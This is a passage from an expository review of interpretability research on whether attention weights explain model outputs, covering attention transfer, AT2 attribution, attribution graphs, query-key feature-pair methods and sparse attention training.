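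Anemia is the exception, where the adversarial guide scored 0.932 and the original scored 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset having mostly positive cases and a few telltale words, which left the adversary closer to the base model than on the other datasets. But a JSD of 0.576 still means that at least 83% of the attention moved, on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter count an equally useful guide as a real alternative, so by their standard the Anemia result favors Jain and Wallace. The adversary may just have moved its attention to other mentions of the same words.

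### Copying attention between image models

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of the guide test in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The researchers copied the attention patterns from every layer of a model that had learned to reconstruct images with missing parts into a new model, which learned everything else from scratch to classify images.

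The new model labeled 85.1% of test images correctly. A model that also learned its own attention from scratch reached 83.0%, and the original model reached 85.7% after further training on the task. The new model also reached 85.7% when it computed its own attention but learned to imitate the original's patterns. Its internal features differed substantially from the original's, so it had not rebuilt the same network. Transferring the attention patterns alone preserved most or all of the benefit of the earlier training.

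Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 source models from 11 families. Attention from seven families helped the new model, by up to 13.9 percentage points. Attention from the other four hurt it, leaving it as much as 5.1 points below a model trained from scratch. This difference between families persisted with longer training and different datasets.

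Qin and colleagues measured the quality of attention patterns by how well they located objects in the image, and the harmful patterns did no worse than the others. They were harmful because all four families have components that the standard new model lacked, such as layers that rescale a block's output. Adding the missing components, with random starting values, made the transferred attention helpful for all four families, although the same components did not improve training from scratch.

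Whether attention is a good guide therefore depends on both the network that computed it and the one that receives it. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention and the other parts of a network depend on each other, but counts against their conclusion that the importance encoded in the weights is independent of the model. When attention fails as a guide, the reason may only be that the receiving network was unsuitable.

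### Learning how much each head should count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, leave the weights in the model that computed them and test them against that model's behavior. They study which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's response, counting a part as influential if removing it would make the response less likely. Measuring this influence directly requires running the model many times for every response, so their method, AT2, predicts it from attention weights.

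A language model's attention heads differ in how much they reveal. In one example, a model has to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attends to the three relevant distances, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated text. AT2 therefore gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ its own coefficient $c_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of text $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}c_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),$$

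where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total attention to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response.

Suppose one head gives two sentences 0.7 and 0.1 of its attention, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The second sentence has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.4. But if the first head has a coefficient of 1 and the second only 0.1, the weighted sums are 0.71 and 0.19, so the first sentence ranks higher.

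To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model on 32 altered versions of each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs in all. In each version, they removed each token of the source text with probability one half. They removed a token by stopping all heads from attending to it, which is itself a way of overriding attention. They then chose the coefficients that made the predicted effects correlate most strongly with the actual effects.

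The evaluation of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions from documents. It also used a reasoning model, to see which of the model's written thoughts had influenced its final answer. One measure was how much less likely a response became after removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing pieces at random.

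On both measures, AT2 did better than averaging all heads or using a gradient method. It did about as well as methods that run many removals for each new response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned for the task. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a response takes less than half as long as running the model once. Removing passages with low AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that require combining two documents.

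AT2 calibrates attention weights by measuring the effects of thousands of removals and learning which heads to rely on. The result is strong evidence that the weights contain information about what a model's output depends on. It doesn't support using ordinary heatmaps as explanations, because the information becomes reliable only after this calibration. The learned coefficients are also specific to each model. The large ones are concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

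Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds up separate scores, so it misses cases where two pieces of text matter only together. They also acknowledge that when a model is about equally likely to write "cat" or "dog", its attention reflects the evidence for both words, although the response contains only one.

Both evaluation measures also test what AT2 is trained to do, which is to predict the effects of removing text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that these two measures tend to favor methods based on leaving text out, and that another measure changes the ranking of methods, especially on two Qwen models. It did not rank AT2 in those comparisons, so AT2's ranking under a different measure is uncertain.

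A weight also carries no information about the vector it multiplies, which is one reason raw attention can mislead. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a score that accounts for the size and direction of what each token adds to a head's output. In experiments that removed tokens from language models' inputs, this score predicted the tokens' importance better than raw attention for every model, dataset and removal rate tested.

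### Similar attention, different dependence

If learned attention captures importance independently of the model, models with similar attention should depend on the same parts of a text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this prediction in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which examines when researchers can study an open language model to learn about a closed one, whose internal values they cannot access.

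The study compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, it removed one sentence at a time, 27,516 in total, and recorded the change in the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to that of "false". For the five open models whose internals were examined, it also averaged the attention from the final position over all heads and layers, then summed this average within each sentence.

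They measured agreement with $r^2$, the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

| What the comparison covers | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Attention in two open models | 0.904 |
| Log-odds of the answers in two open models | 0.650 |
| Effects of removing sentences in two open models | 0.399 |
| Effects of removing sentences, all 11 models | 0.451 |
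| One model's attention and the effects in another | 0.002 |
| One model's attention and the size of the effects in another | 0.199 |
| The same, for sentences of the passage only | 0.136 |

The open models attended to nearly the same sentences but differed considerably in which sentences affected their answers. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead, agreement between models' attention was still 0.801, while agreement on the effects of removal fell to 0.168. Random variation between runs explains little of the difference in sentence effects, since even with that variation $r^2$ could have reached at least 0.913 for every pair of models.

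The figure of 0.002 understates how well attention tracks the effects of removing sentences. Removing a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds of "true", depending on which answer the sentence supports. Attention weights are never negative, so they could not track the direction of these effects even if they ranked their sizes perfectly. Attention accounts for about 20% of the variation in size alone. Part of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect when removed. For sentences of the passage, the figure is 14%, or 11% after correcting for sentence length.

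This is a modest relationship. The distance a removal moved one model's final hidden state predicted the size of the effect in another model much better ($r^2$ = 0.425 for passage sentences).

The models may agree closely on attention partly because the prompts all have instructions, a passage and a question in the same order. Chlenski and colleagues give no separate figure for attention to passage sentences. The models' disagreement about effects would not by itself make attention uninformative. An $r^2$ of 0.399 implies a correlation of 0.63 between two models' effects, so a single score shared by both models could still account for about 80% of the variation in each model's effects. The case against attention therefore depends on the direct comparisons between attention and the effects.

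Those comparisons relate one model's attention to another model's behavior, so they do not test whether attention is faithful to the model that computed it. They also combine the heads with fixed rules, and the scores depend heavily on the rule. Attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, gave scores almost unrelated to those from plain averaging, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. AT2's success with learned coefficients suggests that individual heads may contain information that fixed rules lose.

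Removing text from an open model's prompt sometimes gives a good indication of what a closed model depends on. Chlenski and colleagues selected the third of prompts on which Qwen2.5-14B's answer depended most on a single sentence. On 82% of these, the most influential sentence in the passage was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o, compared with 29% by chance. On the remaining prompts, the two models shared the most influential sentence 47% of the time.

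## Do current methods take attention patterns as given or explain them?

Some methods take attention patterns as given, and others try to explain them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a way of tracing a model's computation that holds its attention patterns constant. Four months later they published an extension that tries to explain the patterns. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, only the original method treats attention as a primitive.

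### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents the computation behind one output as an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity that people can often label, for example as "in an acronym". An edge shows how much one feature raises or lowers the activity of another, or the score of a possible next token.

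These amounts add up only if the effects between features are linear, and much of a transformer is not. For the feed-forward layers, Ameisen and colleagues substitute a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the layers' outputs using features. Attention is nonlinear because the hidden states determine both what a head moves and where it attends. They therefore run the model on a prompt, record every attention pattern, and treat the recorded weights as constants. If $a_{qt}$ is the weight that position $q$ gives to position $t$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head moves, the head's output at $q$ is

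$$\sum_t a_{qt}\,W_{OV}\,x_t .$$

When the attention weights $a_{qt}$ are held constant, the attention output is a linear function of the hidden states $x_t$. The method also holds the denominators in the normalization layers constant, so the input to each feature, before its activation threshold, is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

After Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors, the resulting model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. Without those corrections, and with attention running normally, an 18-layer test model using their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. They caution that an exact match doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they also change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

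Jain and Wallace similarly held attention fixed when they blocked the gradient through the attention weights, but an attribution graph freezes the weights in every head of every layer. This can miss part of a feature's effect. In the invented review "a dull film", the hidden state at "dull" has a token logit of −4 and an attention score of 2.5. Suppose one feature contributes −2 to the logit and 2 to the score. If the weights stay frozen, removing that feature raises the probability of a positive review from 0.05 to 0.18. If the attention module recomputes the weights, the weight on "dull" also drops from 0.74 to 0.27 and the probability rises to 0.33, so the calculation with frozen attention misses more than half of the change.

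### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph for this prompt, edges run directly from "Sally" features at the earlier word to the output "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the word, but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

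Researchers already knew the likely answer. Transformers have induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ameisen and colleagues admit that older methods could show this and that their own might count as a step backwards in this respect.

The omission matters more when nobody knows the answer in advance. When asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the prompt but omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from the same team, says the core remaining problem is to explain why models attend where they do. They had trained substitutes for whole attention layers, but most of these reuse the original model's attention patterns and so cannot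 explain those patterns.

Freezing a model's own attention pattern leaves the output unchanged, because the trained parameters computed that pattern for the same text and the later layers receive their usual inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that replacing the weights degrades the model therefore doesn't apply. But holding the pattern fixed can't show whether the output depends on it, which is what Jain and Wallace substituted other patterns to test.

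Freezing attention patterns makes a graph less reliable for predicting the effect of a change, because the patterns would also change in the real model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes this mismatch between its graphs, which freeze attention, and its feature-swapping tests, which let attention change. The mismatch may explain why some of the swaps failed.

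### Frozen attention in 2026

Some recent methods still freeze attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats it as constant when computing the effects between features. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extend attribution graphs to image generators in which prompt words and image patches attend to one another. They hold the attention weights at the values computed for a given prompt and generation step. They acknowledge that their graphs therefore show where information flows through attention, but not why the model attends there.

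The graphs can still be useful. The image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] often produces a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues used the graph of a "red" feature to find three features on the words for the object that push the color towards red. Suppressing all four features produced the requested color in 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three such prompts, while suppressing the "red" feature alone worked for a minority.

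A fairer comparison, on eight prompts, showed a smaller advantage for the graph. Using the graph to choose the three extra features produced the right color in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% when they were chosen by how often they were active together with the "red" feature. This difference was not statistically significant. The features chosen using the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Attention ran normally during all these tests, so part of the effect may have come through changes in attention that the graphs do not represent.

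### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Queries and keys are linear functions of the hidden states. If each hidden state is a sum of features, the attention score before softmax is therefore a sum over pairs, with one feature from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. In the notation of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), slightly adapted,

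$$s=\sum_i\sum_j z_i\,z'_j\,s_{ij}+\text{bias terms},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the attending position, and $z'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position it attends to. The head's trained query and key matrices map the two features to the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $m$. The activations change with the text, but $s_{ij}$ depends only on the features and the trained parameters.

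Suppose an invented head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The attending position has the features "Aunt", with activation 2, and "sadness", with activation 1. The position of "Sally" has "comes after 'Aunt'", with activation 1.5, and "first name", with activation 1. The table multiplies the two activations by $s_{ij}$ for each pair:

| | "comes after 'Aunt'" | "first name" |
|---|---|---|
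| "Aunt" | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| "sadness" | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

Without the bias terms, the score is 3.5, and 3.0 of it comes from matching "Aunt" with "comes after 'Aunt'". This match is the explanation missing from the attribution graph. Real heads can have thousands of possible pairs, although a few may dominate. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair interacts much more strongly than any other.

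Because of softmax, the attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as this one. If the only other token scores 0.5, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.95, but if it scores 3.5, "Sally" gets 0.50. The table is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the weight by itself.

A large term may even have no effect. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output. Some of the bias terms do just that, because they combine a feature of the attending position with a part of the key that is the same at every position.

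The ratio of two weights is easier to explain. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_u}=s_t-s_u,$$

so the difference between two tables accounts exactly for why position $t$ got more attention than position $u$. A long text has hundreds of competitors, however, and each needs its own comparison.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for the competition between tokens by measuring effects on the attention weight itself. They divide each hidden state into the contributions of earlier components, and use the head's query and key matrices to find the directions along which those contributions can affect attention. A signal is what one component contributes along one of these directions. They rank the signals by their estimated effect on the weight, taking all competing tokens into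 account, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

They traced how models choose the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. In Gemma-2 2B, the resulting graphs had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that did not account for softmax properly. The signals were not always intelligible. An automated test checked whether a short description of a signal fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small and 50% in Pythia-160M, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

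### Why Claude attended to "Sally"

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extend attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. At every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they use sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of features. For each edge of the graph that runs from one position to another, they calculate how much each attention head contributed. They then list the pairs of features that contribute to that head's attention score. This explains both what a head moved and why it attended where it did.

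For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found two groups of heads. One group attends from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This group then records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". The other group attends from the end of the prompt to "Sally". It attends to names, especially names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input that certain heads use to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

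This experiment avoids the main objection to detached weights because the trained parameters still compute the new attention weights, through the query-key computation, from an altered input. That input may be unlike anything the model normally produces, especially when the scaling is strong, so the worry about unnatural states remains.

A head can also attend to the same word for several reasons. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matches the feature for a token that follows "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other, independently of the first match. A single label such as "induction head" would leave out the second reason.

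On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, which is active at 1945. They tend to attend to it somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature on option B and strengthening it on A or C. They could not fully explain how the feature became active at 1945. It seems to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but the sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors obscured the rest.

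### When the choice of head carries the answer

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers yes-or-no questions about the color of a banana. Some heads attend from the color word to "banana" when the two fit together, as with "yellow", and the model answers "Yes". Other heads do so when the two clash, as with "red", and the model answers "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the heads' queries was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish $18+5=23$ from $18+6=23$.

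The model attends to "banana" whether the color is right or wrong, so the position of the attention is little help in telling the two cases apart. Different heads attend in each case. As with Bai and colleagues' classifiers, a heatmap would show which word the model attends to, but not that the model had already determined whether the color was right in computing the attention weights.

These are a handful of prompts on one model, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found further gaps using *HeadVis*, a tool for examining a head's behavior over many texts. One head helps the model read years that the tokenizer splits in two, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly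 only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

In another of their examples, feature pairs explain the attention much better than a heatmap does. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 0.87 of its attention on an unrelated word, "a". The strongest pair matched an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written into the hidden state at "a". The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries mostly left the attention well above that, with a median of 0.27.

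### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no sparse autoencoder, but the researcher has to decide which feature to look for. They collect many queries $q$ and keys $k$ from one head and compare the cases where the query and key match in that feature with the cases where they do not:

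$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^\top\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^\top\mid\text{mismatch}].$$

The matrix $qk^\top$ contains the product of every query entry with every key entry, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If the two groups differ only in the match, all other influences cancel. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its most important directions, then shows how many dimensions the feature occupies and where they lie.

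Lee and colleagues first tried this method on small attention heads that had to find one of 16 items by two hidden properties. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it represented the two properties in shared dimensions, and the method failed to separate them.

They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, the prompt lists items and then names a category, and certain heads attend to the items in that category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping only those five dimensions between the keys of, say, a fruit and an animal moved much more attention from one to the other than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use features the method did not find.

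In another task, the prompt places nine objects in labeled boxes and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A model can find the box by the object's position in the order or by the object's identity. Position took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either one moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

The method also divides each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, order raised the score of one wrong box and identity raised that of another. Such mistakes can be invisible after softmax. If the two sets of dimensions overlap, the division is not unique, because the overlap is assigned to whichever feature comes first in the calculation. Lee and colleagues also warn that the features people choose may not be the units the model uses.

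### Retraining a model to attend less

Dense attention patterns are hard to explain with any method, so Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) train a model to have sparser ones in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They add a gate to every connection between two positions in an existing language model and continue training it. The gate's probability of opening depends on the query and the key, and a closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit.

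| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (reached within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens. At that length, 0.22% of a head's attention table is about nine entries, so most positions in a typical head attend to nothing. The open weights are no longer rescaled to sum to 1, so a head can give every token zero weight, which ordinary softmax does not allow.

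Sparse attention in the 2021 LSTM classifiers did little to identify the important words, because the encoder had already mixed information from different words. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so removing attention connections in every layer also limits this mixing.

The resulting models are easier to analyze. When copying a letter sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. When the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads account for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of those five heads depend mainly on features for "opposite"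 and "large", much as Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt in Claude.

It is less certain that any of this explains the original model. The procedure resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's training of adversaries, except that it rewards sparse attention instead of attention that differs from the original model's. Draye and colleagues also add a term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's. The drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests that training reorganized the computation and did not just remove unnecessary parts. This objection does not apply if people use the sparse model itself, because then the sparse model is the one that needs explaining.

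### Is the link to the parameters restored?

Query-key methods restore much of the link to the trained parameters that Wiegreffe and Pinter found missing from detached attention weights. Kamath and colleagues explain a head's attention score by how its trained matrices act on particular features, and Lee and colleagues identify the dimensions in which queries and keys interact. Both methods explain much more than a heatmap does, and they let researchers predict how attention will change when a feature changes, at least in the cases they tested.

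The features, however, come from a separately trained network or from the researcher's own categories. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by dividing each of the model's own weight matrices into many simple components, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one text. The query and key matrices are then sums of components, so an attention score is a sum over pairs of one query component and one key component.

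In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, one such pair is responsible for attention to the previous few tokens. Its two components are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens and work across several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had it, while removing other query components made almost no difference. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a related method and confirms the role of query and key components in one head by showing that removing them shifts the head's attention pattern.

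The division is not yet reliable enough to count as a full account of the parameters. Components that the method marks as unneeded for a text should be removable in any combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations, those found after 20 steps changed the output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, and those found after 320 steps changed it by 40.2, a drastic change.

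None of these methods explains why training produced the parameters, although Wiegreffe and Pinter appealed to training as well as to the parameters. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) studied models with a single attention layer. They found that attention concentrates more on the relevant tokens if the query-key parameters learn faster than the parameters that determine what information is moved, while predictive performance stays about the same. A sharp heatmap may therefore partly reflect the relative speed of learning, which a correct list of feature pairs for the finished model would not reveal.

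As future work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing each training update in terms of their parameter components, which could show how a training step changes where the model attends.
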